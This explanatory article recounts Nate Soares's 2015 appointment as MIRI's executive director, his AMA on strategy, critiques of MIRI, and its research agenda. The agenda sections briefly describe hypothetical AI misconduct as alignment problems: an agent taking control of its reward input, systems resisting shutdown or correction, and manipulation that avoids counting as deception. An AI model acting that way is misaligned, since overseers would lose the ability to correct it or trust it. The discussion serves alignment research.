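# Nate Soares's appointment as executive director of MIRI in 2015

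## What MIRI announced in May 2015 and how it presented the change

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. On 6 May 2015 it announced on its blog that its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was leaving and that Nate Soares, one of its researchers, would succeed him. Soares took over on 1 June. He had come to MIRI from Google a little over a year earlier, and by his own account this was his first professional leadership role.

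MIRI's main subject at the time was AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what their makers intend. Very few people worked on it full time. In a public question session that June, Soares said MIRI's research team had three people. At the end of the year, in *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015), he still described MIRI as the only organisation that specialised in long-term technical AI safety research. The change of director came just as university researchers and technology companies were beginning to take up the subject, which gave it wider interest than a change at such a small institute would normally have beyond its donors.

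### MIRI before the handover

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. Its declared purpose at first was to create a "Friendly" AI itself, but much of its activity took other forms. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference. Yudkowsky wrote the essays on reasoning that seeded the discussion site LessWrong, and then a serial Harry Potter fan fiction through which several of the larger donors discovered the institute. Administration was a weak point, and for 2009 the institute reported that two former employees had stolen $118,803.

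Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. Over the next year the institute sold the Summit, took its present name in January 2013 and began holding research workshops. In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and turn to mathematical research. Timelines credits him with making MIRI more professional and improving its relations with donors and AI researchers.

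In *Tumblr on MIRI* (October 2014), the blogger Scott Alexander discussed a complaint from a Tumblr user who had looked at MIRI's output over the previous decade and called it "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". Alexander thought part of this was mean-spirited. It was also partly out of date, since MIRI had made research its main focus only eighteen months earlier. But the complaint shows that MIRI's older reputation persisted among some people close to its donors half a year before the handover.

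Meanwhile, the audience for the subject had grown. In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, an adviser to MIRI, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if machines became more intelligent than humans. From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit less than a year old, held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and the groups studying long-term risk. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Soares attended. The meeting led to an open letter with many signatories, a research priorities document that drew heavily on MIRI's work, and a grants programme, to which Elon Musk gave $10 million.

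MIRI saw interest rising in 2014 and planned a larger research team then, according to its *2015 in review* (2016). In January 2015, shortly after the Puerto Rico conference, its staff concluded that funding for the field was about to improve and "decided to start gearing up for growth", according to *Grants and fundraisers*, a MIRI blog post from that summer. Muehlhauser was still director, so Soares inherited the policy that he would soon present as a top priority.

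### Muehlhauser's farewell

In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser gave one reason for leaving: he had a passion for research and had accepted a research position at GiveWell, starting on 1 June. He wrote that when the board asked him to become director in 2011, he was reluctant to leave his research post but agreed because he wanted to do what best served MIRI's mission. He mentioned no disagreement with anyone at MIRI and promised to keep supporting the institute "both financially and as a close advisor". Muehlhauser (2015), in *June 2015 Newsletter*, repeated that promise and linked to further details of his move.

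Muehlhauser's move to GiveWell might have surprised readers who remembered that it had declined to recommend the institute in 2012. Muehlhauser did not mention this and called GiveWell, like MIRI, "an excellent cultural fit". There seems to have been little bitterness at MIRI about Karnofsky's critique. When asked about the institute's biggest mistakes, Soares said that some of the obvious ones could be found in the critique, and that Muehlhauser had tried to pass on the lessons.

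Later documents name a different employer for Muehlhauser. Soares wrote at the end of 2015 that his predecessor had left for the Open Philanthropy Project, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* lists Muehlhauser among that project's new staff. Both names are right, because GiveWell ran the project jointly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to Karnofsky (2014) in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. The project was then only a brand with a website, and its staff formally worked for one partner or the other. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and now operates as Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser has stayed throughout. He started as a research analyst and now leads its grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, according to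 his staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*.

The Open Philanthropy Project helped fund the FLI grants, and MIRI received some of that money in 2015. MIRI's former director thus remained its adviser while working for the Open Philanthropy Project, one of its indirect funders. Readers of the May announcement could hardly have foreseen this, since it named only GiveWell.

On the succession itself Muehlhauser was brief. Soares had "unanimous support from myself and the rest of the Board", a phrase which also shows that Muehlhauser sat on the board that approved his successor. Soares was the "top choice for many reasons", and Muehlhauser listed them:

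- commitment to the mission
- technical ability
- a strong work ethic
- speed in acquiring new skills
- working well with others
- clear communication
- thinking through large strategic questions
- "other aspects of executive capability"

He based all of this on Soares's year at MIRI. Most of the items would fit equally well in a reference for a good researcher. The two most relevant to running an institute, strategic thinking and executive capability, come last, and he gave no example of either. He did not mention managing staff or raising money.

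The post ended by inviting mathematicians, computer scientists and experienced executives to apply to MIRI. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI was looking for more "research and executive capacity" and would need more of both once he had left and Soares had moved out of research. This is the only place where he acknowledged a drawback to the appointment. Soares's count of three researchers in June appears to exclude himself, because the way MIRI later numbered its fellows (full-time members of the core research team) makes sense only if he was no longer one of them. If so, his promotion took away one of MIRI's four researchers.

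### Soares's introduction

Soares first addressed MIRI's supporters the day before he started as executive director. *Introductions* gave them a short professional biography. He attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013 while working at Google, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. Over the next year he wrote a dozen papers, half of them as primary author. Six belonged to the technical agenda, MIRI's list of open mathematical problems. The team had put the agenda together in time for the Puerto Rico conference, and the research priorities document cited it extensively. Soares also went to five other conferences, spoke at three of them, and compiled a research guide for students who wanted to enter the field.

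This is a lot for one year, but Soares did not say how many of the dozen papers had passed peer review. MIRI often issued work first as a technical report and submitted it to a conference later. In the same weeks, MIRI announced two conference papers that Soares had co-authored. One had already appeared as a technical report, and the other condensed material from an earlier report. The number of papers is better evidence that Soares worked hard and was central to MIRI's research than of how academics outside MIRI rated the results.

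Soares said he had a natural inclination towards leadership, and cited leading a school robotics team, managing two volunteer theatres, presiding over an entrepreneurs' club and co-founding "a startup or two". He acknowledged that he had not held a professional leadership role before, and said he was grateful to be able to draw on the board, the advisers and Muehlhauser, with whom he had spent much of the previous few weeks in conversation. He also noted that Muehlhauser and the management team had spent about a year tightening up day-to-day operations. This partly answers the worry about his inexperience, since a new director has less to learn at once if the office is orderly and his predecessor is available to advise him. How well the arrangement would work depended on how much of the job was routine, and MIRI was planning to grow quickly.

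In the rest of the post, Soares wrote that discussion of long-term AI risk had "finally hit the mainstream", and he thanked donors for years of support that had helped bring this about. He said growing the research team was one of his top priorities, and announced that Jessica Taylor would join as a researcher in August.

The main dates, all in 2015, run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May | Muehlhauser announces his departure and Soares's appointment |
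| 11 May | FLI publishes its congratulations |
| 31 May | Soares introduces himself on MIRI's blog |
| 1 June | Soares becomes executive director |
| 3 June | Date on the LessWrong copy of his introduction |
| 11 June | Soares answers questions on the Effective Altruism Forum |

Soares probably took over on Monday 1 June 2015, the date Muehlhauser had given in the newsletter. On 10 June, Soares also wrote that he had taken the reins on Monday of the previous week. Timelines gives 3–4 June instead. The date on the LessWrong copy of *Taking the reins at MIRI* (So8res, 2015; So8res is Soares's username) seems to support this, because Soares wrote there that he would be taking over "in a few hours". But he also wrote in the same post that he would start on Monday morning, and 3 June was a Wednesday, so the LessWrong date is probably late.

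### Continuity, and what the posts left out

Both men presented the handover as a continuation. Muehlhauser wrote of a "solid foundation" and a research programme gathering momentum, and Soares wrote that he was honoured to continue an improving trend. Departing and arriving directors usually write this way, so their wording is weak evidence, but the record outside the two posts supports them. MIRI had turned to mathematical research in 2013 and decided in January 2015 to grow, and Soares had helped write the agenda he would now oversee. In a June "ask me anything" (AMA) session, someone asked Soares what he would do differently from Muehlhauser. He replied that the biggest shift would probably be more engagement with mainstream academia, but added that Muehlhauser would probably have moved that way too.

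In May, MIRI gave supporters no account of its strategy or of how the board had reached its decision. "Top choice" implies that the board had at least considered other candidates, but Muehlhauser did not say who they were, whether any came from outside MIRI, or why the board preferred a first-time director to someone who had already run a research institute. These omissions are defensible, since employers seldom discuss rejected candidates in public, a farewell letter is an odd place for a strategic plan, and a board that wants to keep its present course has good reason to promote someone who helped to set it. But the appeal for experienced executives in the last paragraph suggests that MIRI knew it was short of the experience Soares lacked, and donors had to take the board's judgement on trust.

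Muehlhauser had published a strategic plan in mid-2014. MIRI issued no such plan in 2015, and instead explained its intentions in a series of posts during its July and August fundraiser. Until then, the AMA was the fullest statement of Soares's views. In it, he listed some of the lessons Muehlhauser had tried to pass on: systematising and outsourcing busywork, attacking the biggest constraint first, and relying less on one's own models and more on advice from people who have already succeeded at something similar. Soares added that "it remains to be seen whether I actually learned them".

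### How outsiders took the news

The response was friendly, and most of it came from people already on good terms with MIRI. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, wrote on its behalf in *MIRI's New Executive Director* (Krakovna, 2015) that Muehlhauser had done "an awesome job", that Soares had contributed greatly over the past year, and that FLI looked forward to the course he would set. FLI had worked closely with MIRI and was then running a grant competition to which MIRI had applied. Her note shows that the two organizations had a good relationship, but it is not an outside assessment of the choice of Soares.

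Soares, posting as So8res, wrote a separate opening for LessWrong, where many of MIRI's earliest supporters had gathered. He acknowledged the community's "key role" in MIRI's history and hoped to keep its support as MIRI "moves towards the mainstream". The post drew ten comments, most of them good wishes. One reader had worried that Muehlhauser would be hard to replace, but no longer did now that Soares was the successor. Another said Soares would do well if he kept publishing technical papers of the same quality. The highest-scoring comment, with 33 points, was a link about what Muehlhauser would be doing next. The site hid two comments that readers had voted down. Nobody in the visible thread asked about the selection or about Soares's lack of management experience.

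Participants in the AMA asked harder questions. Muehlhauser had written in the June newsletter that he was excited to watch Soares take MIRI "to the next level", and one participant asked Soares what the next level was.

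## Soares's case for a larger theory team, and the objections to it

In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) said that MIRI should grow its research team and then engage more with mainstream academia. In another answer, he said that writing and publishing more was also a very high priority. The May posts had listed growth as a priority without arguing for it, but he gave his reasons in the AMA.

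### Why growth came first

Soares made hiring the top priority "because otherwise nothing will ever be unblocked". Three researchers were running workshops, assessing possible recruits, attending conferences, doing new research, writing it up and trying to publish it. Writing was the worst bottleneck, so he wanted researchers who could write quickly and well. He also wanted, before long, someone who would follow the technical work but spend most of their time on outreach and on guiding other researchers. He said neither job needed quite as much technical ability as making new breakthroughs.

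Journals had rejected several MIRI papers because of their "weird AI motivation", and Soares expected this to happen less now that the subject was more respectable. Many of MIRI's problems were still "preformal", meaning that nobody had yet turned them from vague philosophical questions into definite mathematical ones. He thought academics were much better at exploring formalised problems than at formalising them, so if MIRI did the formalising, many more people could help with the rest. On this view, if academics read MIRI's papers, a few extra theorists could have an effect well beyond their own work.

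Once the first team was growing steadily, MIRI might expand it faster or start a second team with a different approach to alignment, and Soares left that choice for later.

Soares said that MIRI was short of talent rather than money, but that successful hiring would soon reverse this. By his account, MIRI had sent several donors to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, the year before because FHI had the larger funding gap, which is some evidence that MIRI was not short of money. When one participant suggested that Elon Musk's gift to the field had made small donations less valuable, Soares disagreed. He said that ten more donors as generous as four he named would bring in as much each year as the Thiel Foundation, and that he did not expect MIRI to be able to fund itself with grants and large gifts alone for a while.

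Several of his forecasts were specific enough to check later.

| Subject | Forecast | How sure he was |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Jessica Taylor joins in August, and a handful of new researchers join before the end of 2015 | Taylor had accepted; the handful was "quite plausible" |
| Money | MIRI is short of funds again by the end of the year | "pretty likely" |
| Papers | Output in 2015 is similar to 2014, with a small handful of peer-reviewed papers and a larger handful of technical reports | Stated without a hedge |
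| Later papers | More and better publications from 2016 | "hopefully" |
| Events | Four or five more workshops over the summer, and a July fellows programme run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills | Already arranged |

### Measures of success and lessons from 2012

When someone asked how MIRI measured its own success, Soares first joked that it counted the number of friendly AIs produced. Then he gave a serious list:

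- posts on the agent foundations forum, a site for MIRI's kind of technical work
- papers written, and collaborative papers among them
- papers published in journals and conferences, and in prestigious ones
- conferences attended
- research associates, and people who had attended a workshop
- people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result
- progress on the core technical problems
- the size of the research team
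- the money available

Most of these measures count activity, so MIRI could raise them by being busier. Acceptance by a good journal and results from outsiders are better tests because MIRI does not control them. Progress on the core problems mattered most, but Soares called it "very fuzzy" and said MIRI therefore had to track the concrete numbers as well. He gave no target for any item.

The lack of targets matters because Karnofsky (2012) had complained that the institute had committed itself only to basic measures, such as a new website, and vague ones, such as publishing more papers. Soares's list was much fuller, but "more papers" was still a large part of it. Karnofsky's critique became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

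Karnofsky also complained that the organisation published little for its size and that its core staff seemed to spend their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. In his view, they appeared to think themselves unusually rational without the achievements to show for it, and they gave low priority to engaging with critics. He took the 2009 theft, which amounted to more than a fifth of that year's budget, as a major failure of hiring or financial controls. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, largely accepted the criticism of the institute's past competence.

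One lesson that Muehlhauser tried to pass on to Soares was about taking advice, and it probably came from his own experience at the institute. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote in 2012 that he had solved almost every management problem by reading the experts, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing as they said. When he first telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Another lesson was about the biggest constraint, and Soares was already applying it when he ranked hiring above everything else.

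### The five-year hope: "fully naturalized AIXI"

Soares named one research goal he would most like to reach within five years, a "fully naturalized AIXI". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Since the agent does not know how its environment works, it considers every environment that a program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the weight it gives to a series of percepts e after a series of actions a is, up to a constant factor,

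ξ(e‖a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over every program p that outputs e when given a, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A program counts twice as much as one that is one bit longer. As percepts come in, AIXI learns by dropping from the sum the programs that predicted something else. To act, it considers all possible futures up to some horizon and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at each later step.

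*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting of environments. Other agents can still earn more in some individual environments. No computer can run AIXI, because the sum is not computable.

Soares was more concerned that AIXI stands outside the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but cannot be altered by anything in the game. A real AI runs on hardware inside its own environment, where people can copy it, damage it or switch it off. AIXI also has to be larger than whatever it reasons about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes this precise. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI itself in this way. So if the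 environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is missing from the first one's hypotheses.

Soares illustrated the gap with a machine whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Even with unlimited computing power, he said, he would not know how to write that program. AIXI shows part of the reason, because it maximises a reward that arrives through its input. If it gained control of that input, it could score perfectly without making any diamond.

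Writing the goal directly in terms of carbon raises another difficulty, which Soares called the ontology identification problem. Suppose the programmers award a point for every carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the machine later replaces its atomic model of matter with a nuclear one. It should work out that "carbon" now means nuclei with six protons, and perhaps ask its makers about isotopes. But it might decide that none of these nuclei is true carbon and search the universe for a hidden supply. Diamond is a good example because it is much simpler than anything people value, so the difficulties that remain don't come from the vagueness of ethics.

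A "fully naturalized" AIXI would be a solid theory of how to build an aligned AI by brute force, given unlimited computing power. Soares said it would need, among other things, a better account of how an agent should judge the consequences of actions it does not take, and a theory of how an agent smaller than its environment can reason soundly. He called five years "pretty wildly optimistic" and said concrete progress on any one topic in the technical agenda would thrill him.

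He was right to be cautious. MIRI researchers did develop reflective AIXI, a version that can treat equally powerful agents as part of its environment. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, but it still assumes unlimited computation, which is a serious limitation. Wyeth and Hutter also examined a more direct fix, in which the agent assumes that the same rules produce its actions and its percepts. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn even an environment that just repeats each action back to it. Whether it would also fail when choosing its own actions was still an open question in 2025.

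### Theory without a working system

One participant asked how MIRI could make its work relevant to future AI developers without concrete feedback. Karnofsky had raised this worry more forcefully in 2012, arguing that complex plans usually fail without feedback and that the institute seemed to be preparing to stake everything on a theory that nobody could test first. Even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that an AI's goals were safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if someone then switched it on. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who had proposed one of the decision theories that MIRI studied. Dai had pointed out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still publish security proofs that are wrong, or that are correct but rest on a faulty definition of security. Karnofsky also thought that any theory written so early would most likely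 prove irrelevant, and some of the institute's work reminded him of an attempt to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

Soares answered with the example of Andrey Kolmogorov, a mathematician who helped formalize probability theory. If asked how he would make his theory useful to later reasoners, Kolmogorov could fairly have said that he was still working out what "probability" meant. Soares also argued that mathematics provides its own feedback, and wrote that feedback does not get much more concrete than "your idea provably doesn't work". For example, Stuart Armstrong of FHI had proposed a formal definition of a "utility-indifferent" agent, which would be indifferent to whether some event, such as its own shutdown, takes place. Soares's colleague Benja Fallenstein then showed that such an agent would give in to blackmail.

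This refutes the claim that MIRI had no feedback at all. But while a proof can show that a proposed agent lacks a property its designers wanted, it cannot show that they wanted the right property, or that real AI systems will resemble the agent in the proof. Dai and Karnofsky feared errors of those last two kinds. The comparison with Kolmogorov also makes MIRI's position look stronger than it was, because he could check his axioms against centuries of experience with gambling, insurance and the analysis of measurements, whereas MIRI had no advanced agents to check its models against. Soares accepted that the theory might be irrelevant if, for example, AI came from emulating human brains, or if people could build a safe system without understanding why it worked. He thought the first unlikely, and the second not likely enough "to bet the universe on it". His research guide prompted a related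 argument about how much practical AI knowledge newcomers needed.

### An unproven cause

A different doubt came from inside effective altruism, the movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. In *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, Wildeford (2013), then writing as Peter Hurford, accepted that the far future matters most but doubted that anyone could influence it reliably. He cited funding MIRI papers as one example of a plan that merely sounds sensible.

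His evidence came from charities that are much easier to study. By one widely quoted estimate, treating people for parasitic worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet, and the corrected figure was $326.43. If estimates can be too optimistic by a factor of about a hundred where researchers can collect data, he argued, donors should expect larger errors where researchers cannot. Long plans also fail more often than people expect, since a plan with ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely to succeed, has only a 35 per cent chance of success. He compared giving to causes without such data to buying a lottery ticket without knowing the odds, and preferred to fund proven programmes or research that would teach donors something.

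Soares objected to the word "speculative". He argued that research on containing nuclear reactions would not have been speculative in 1942, when the Manhattan Project was already working on a bomb. In 2015 companies and governments were spending billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable, so work on its safety addressed something people were already trying to build. He also thought Wildeford had chosen the wrong comparison. People are bad at engineering social change, he argued, but they have often succeeded in laying the mathematical foundations of a new field, as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church did for computing and Claude Shannon did for information theory. He agreed that any single team would probably fail to solve alignment, and concluded that donors should fund several.

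The nuclear comparison is a good argument that the problem deserved attention, but a weaker one that anyone could do useful work on it yet. In Soares's version of 1942, physicists already knew that a chain reaction was possible, whereas in 2015 nobody knew how an advanced AI would work, and his 90 per cent range for its arrival ran from 5 to 80 years. Wildeford's objection in the essay, that people remember the attempts that worked and never hear of the others, could be made against Soares's list of successful founders. Soares seems to have seen this weakness, since he said he would welcome a quantitative test. Funding several teams is sound advice for a whole field, but it does not help a donor judge how good MIRI is, and Soares knew of no other group working towards the same kind of theory.

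The exchange narrowed the disagreement. In the same thread, Wildeford said he regretted writing so much about what was "unproven". He had meant to favour work with tight feedback loops and an experimental approach, and he thought MIRI met that description in some ways but not others. Another participant, John Maxwell, suggested that MIRI's work, like most mathematics, was incremental but not empirical.

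### Speeding up dangerous AI

During the session, Wei Dai asked how to tell whether MIRI's strategy did more good than harm overall, which he did not know. He wrote that its work might turn out to be irrelevant if mainstream researchers reached advanced AI by imitating the brain or by trial and error, or might do harm if MIRI published ideas that helped others build unsafe AI. Karnofsky had gone further in 2012. He thought the institute was encouraging people to build "agents", which carry out the plans they calculate, and he considered these more dangerous than "tools" such as Google Maps, which only displays the best route and leaves the decision to the user. Its work would very probably have no effect on the risk of human extinction, he thought, but he expected any effect it did have to raise that risk.

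Soares told Dai that he could see only two routes to a good outcome. Either someone builds an aligned AI that can stop others from creating dangerous ones, or countries coordinate on a very large scale. He found the first slightly more promising. Without either, he expected almost every path to end in unaligned AI, so if MIRI's ideas sped up AI development, they would mostly bring forward losses that were coming anyway, while also making some wins possible. He admitted that a good theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could in principle work out but has not) would probably bring advanced AI closer. But he would rather have ten years and systems built on solid foundations than twenty years that produced "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

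The argument holds if its main premise is true, but that premise is very strong. If the world had even a fair chance of a good outcome without MIRI's theory, hurrying would sometimes turn a good outcome into a bad one. The choice between ten years and twenty also assumes that the people who build AI in the shorter period will use the sound foundations. Anyone can use published ideas, and a developer in a hurry might take only those that make a system more capable. Soares said less about the risk that the theory would be irrelevant. Dai's question about this looks stronger now, because AI has since advanced mostly through training large neural networks and seeing what works, which is close to the trial and error Dai described.

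Hurrying also leaves less time for countries to coordinate, and Soares considered that work badly neglected. When someone asked which part of reducing the risk of human extinction most needed people, he named policy work and international coordination. He wrote that working out how to build an aligned AI is not enough, because someone must then build it, and that is much harder during an arms race. He expected to think far more about global coordination as director than he had as a researcher, but none of the measures of success he listed that day concerned it.

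## The research guide and the dispute over what newcomers should study

A larger theory team needed recruits who could already follow the work, and Soares had written a reading list for them well before he became director. MIRI announced the list on its blog on 6 November 2014 and promised to update it regularly as new lines of research opened up. It replaced course recommendations by Louie Helm, then at MIRI, which had started Soares on the path to becoming a MIRI researcher.

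### From a broad syllabus to a narrow one

*Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (Helm, 2013) recommended 22 subjects, including cognitive science, functional programming, quantum computing, machine learning and model theory. Helm had first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem, but came to see it as mostly a mathematical one. He included a course on AI, but warned that the field had no general algorithm to teach and that researchers would have to go back to mathematics and build their own methods. So MIRI already thought of its problem as mathematical before Soares wrote anything.

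Soares explained on LessWrong that Helm had listed subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, whereas he himself wanted only what a reader needed to follow MIRI's active research. He dropped programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, parallel and quantum computing, and machine learning. The first version had no general AI textbook either. These cuts made the list much shorter, which matters to a student working alone, but they also tied the student's preparation to the problems that one small institute was studying that year.

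Soares wrote *A Guide to MIRI's Research* for students who hoped to join MIRI and professionals from other fields who wanted to catch up. He advised them to start with the basics, mainly set theory, computability, logic and probability, and then to pick one research topic, study it in depth and try to contribute to it. They could contribute by attending a MIRI workshop, or by solving an open problem from the agent foundations forum and posting the result there. He warned that workshops were infrequent and had few places, and that forum posts could be hard for outsiders to understand.

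Soares didn't want anyone to work through the list out of duty. He told readers to skip what they already knew, change topics if they were bored, and replace any textbook they disliked. He admitted that he had not read the game theory textbook he recommended.

### The six research topics

The topics in the current guide differ a little from those of November 2014 because Soares later revised it to match the technical agenda (Soares 2015, *MIRI's technical agenda*). In the agenda itself, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain that they wanted problems that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, that would help with aligned systems in particular, and that nobody could safely leave for an AI to solve. They thought program verification, the use of proofs to check that software meets its specification,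 was essential, but left it out because plenty of researchers were already working on it.

**Realistic world-models.** Soares asked what should replace Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, the basis for AIXI, when the reasoner is part of the world it observes. An answer would require specifying which possible worlds contain a given program, how much more weight to give simpler worlds, and how to score the program's learning. This topic also includes the diamond problem.

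The problem in decision theory is to identify an agent's best action, given a complete description of the world, the agent inside it and a set of preferences. Soares thought nobody could yet define that action in general, even with unlimited computing power.

Soares illustrated logical uncertainty with a box that has a complicated machine inside, one chute where a ball enters and two where it can leave. Someone might know exactly how the machine works but not have had time to work out which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein suggested letting a limited reasoner treat any assignment of true and false to logical statements as possible until it finds a contradiction. They still needed a reasonable set of starting probabilities.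 Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined one with attractive properties, but other researchers had proved that no program could even approximate it.

Soares and Fallenstein named **Vingean reflection** after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. An AI that designs a more capable successor cannot check it by working out everything it would do, since the successor would then not be smarter. The AI has to rely on a general argument, for example that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons in much the same way. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency. So an agent that trusts only what such a system proves cannot prove that a successor using the same system is sound, and letting the agent assume that its own proofs are always right leads to contradictions.

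A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. MIRI concentrated on a shutdown button that the AI has no incentive to press or to stop others from pressing. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that penalties for deception would work, because a capable system could look for ways to manipulate people that fell just outside the definition of deception.

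**Value learning.** Suppose the designers train a system by labeling scenes of happy people "good" and scenes of sad people "bad". The system might conclude that people value smiling, human-shaped objects, and build many tiny animatronic figures. It therefore has to notice when its examples are ambiguous and ask its operators what they meant. But if it spends three weeks on unimportant questions, such as whether people still matter at different altitudes, the operators may have stopped paying attention by the time it asks an important one.

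### A program that chooses the wrong action

Soares illustrated the decision theory problem with a short program. The agent is a function inside a larger program called Universe. There are three possible actions, One, Two and Three, and three outcomes, Lo, Med and Hi, from worst to best. The agent has a model of what each action leads to, while a table in Universe, the "territory", determines the actual outcome.

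| Action | Outcome in the agent's model | Outcome in the territory |
|---|---|---|
| One | Lo | Lo |
| Two | Hi | Med |
| Three | Med | Hi |

The program runs as follows.

1. Universe calls the agent.
2. The agent looks in its model for the action that leads to Hi, and finds Two.
3. The agent returns Two.
4. Universe looks up Two in the territory, and the outcome is Med.

The table shows that Three would have produced Hi, but it is hard to define a procedure that reaches this answer for any universe and any agent. The natural approach is to work out what would happen if the agent chose each action, then pick the action with the best result. But this agent is fixed code with no input and always returns Two, so there is no run of the program in which it returns Three.

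The statement "the agent returns Three" is therefore false in the same way as "two plus two is five", and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. "If the agent returned Three, the outcome would be Hi" is true, but so is "if the agent returned Three, the outcome would be Lo", and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

People get around this without noticing, by replacing the agent with "Three" and reading off the result. That works here because Universe uses the agent's answer only once. Soares and Fallenstein gave an example where it fails, in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one changes one copy's action and holds the other's fixed, defection looks best. Both copies then defect, although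 two identical programs can never act differently and both would have done better by cooperating.

Changing both copies together seems an obvious repair, but Soares and Fallenstein then asked what counts as a copy. The opponent might be the same algorithm written in another programming language, or a program that makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time. They thought real agents would face such cases whenever others acted on good but imperfect predictions of the agents' behaviour. They had no general rule, but there were some encouraging results. One group had written programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove enough about each other, without letting a defector exploit them.

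The example supports Soares's claim that more computing power would not remove the problem, because the missing part is a definition. It is weaker evidence that a practical system needs that definition. An engineer can build a machine that tries out actions in a simulation and usually picks good ones. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that flawed methods might be enough for smarter-than-human systems, but they feared that such systems would make systematic mistakes where nobody could correct them.

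### The dispute over the missing AI textbook

Soares also posted the guide on LessWrong, where it drew 63 comments. A reader called devi noticed that the new list had far less computer science than Helm's and no book on AI, and asked whether the guide had a different aim or Soares thought the subject was not useful. Soares answered that the different aim was mostly the reason. He said that knowing what modern AI could do was "quite nice", but that readers could understand MIRI's current problems without it.

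Another commenter, whose posts the site now shows as anonymous, found this very hard to take seriously. The commenter argued that working AI programs simplify general theories so that they can run on real hardware, and that a theory of safe AI is useless if those simplifications break its assumptions. The commenter wanted the list to include, at a minimum, the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The commenter was trying to build a general AI at home in spare time, and wrote "I am MIRI's nightmare scenario". In the commenter's view, MIRI needed to reach exactly this kind of person, but the commenter followed its work and found it of no value.

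The commenter took a further argument from the textbook's early chapters on search. A program that looks for a path of k steps, with b choices at each step, may have to examine about b^k paths. If it searches forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet, it examines about 2b^(k/2). With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 paths instead of a million. MIRI was searching only forwards, from first principles, and the commenter wanted it to work backwards as well, from designs that people could build towards safer ones.

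Soares replied that MIRI was still trying to define "friendly" behaviour and could not start searching for a design until it knew what to search for. He compared this work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a computer could in principle play perfect chess. The computer would lay out every possible continuation of the game as a branching tree, mark each final position as a win, loss or draw, and work back from the end, assuming that each player always picks the best move. No computer can build the whole tree, but the description defines what practical chess programs approximate. Soares said Shannon could write it without knowing much about the game-playing techniques of his day. It then took about half a century, and a great deal of practical knowledge, to produce a program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Soares expected AI safety to reach that practical stage eventually.

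In the technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein went back further, to 1836, when Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas nothing in chess dictates the next move. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that Shannon's impractical algorithm was a great insight compared with Poe's confusion.

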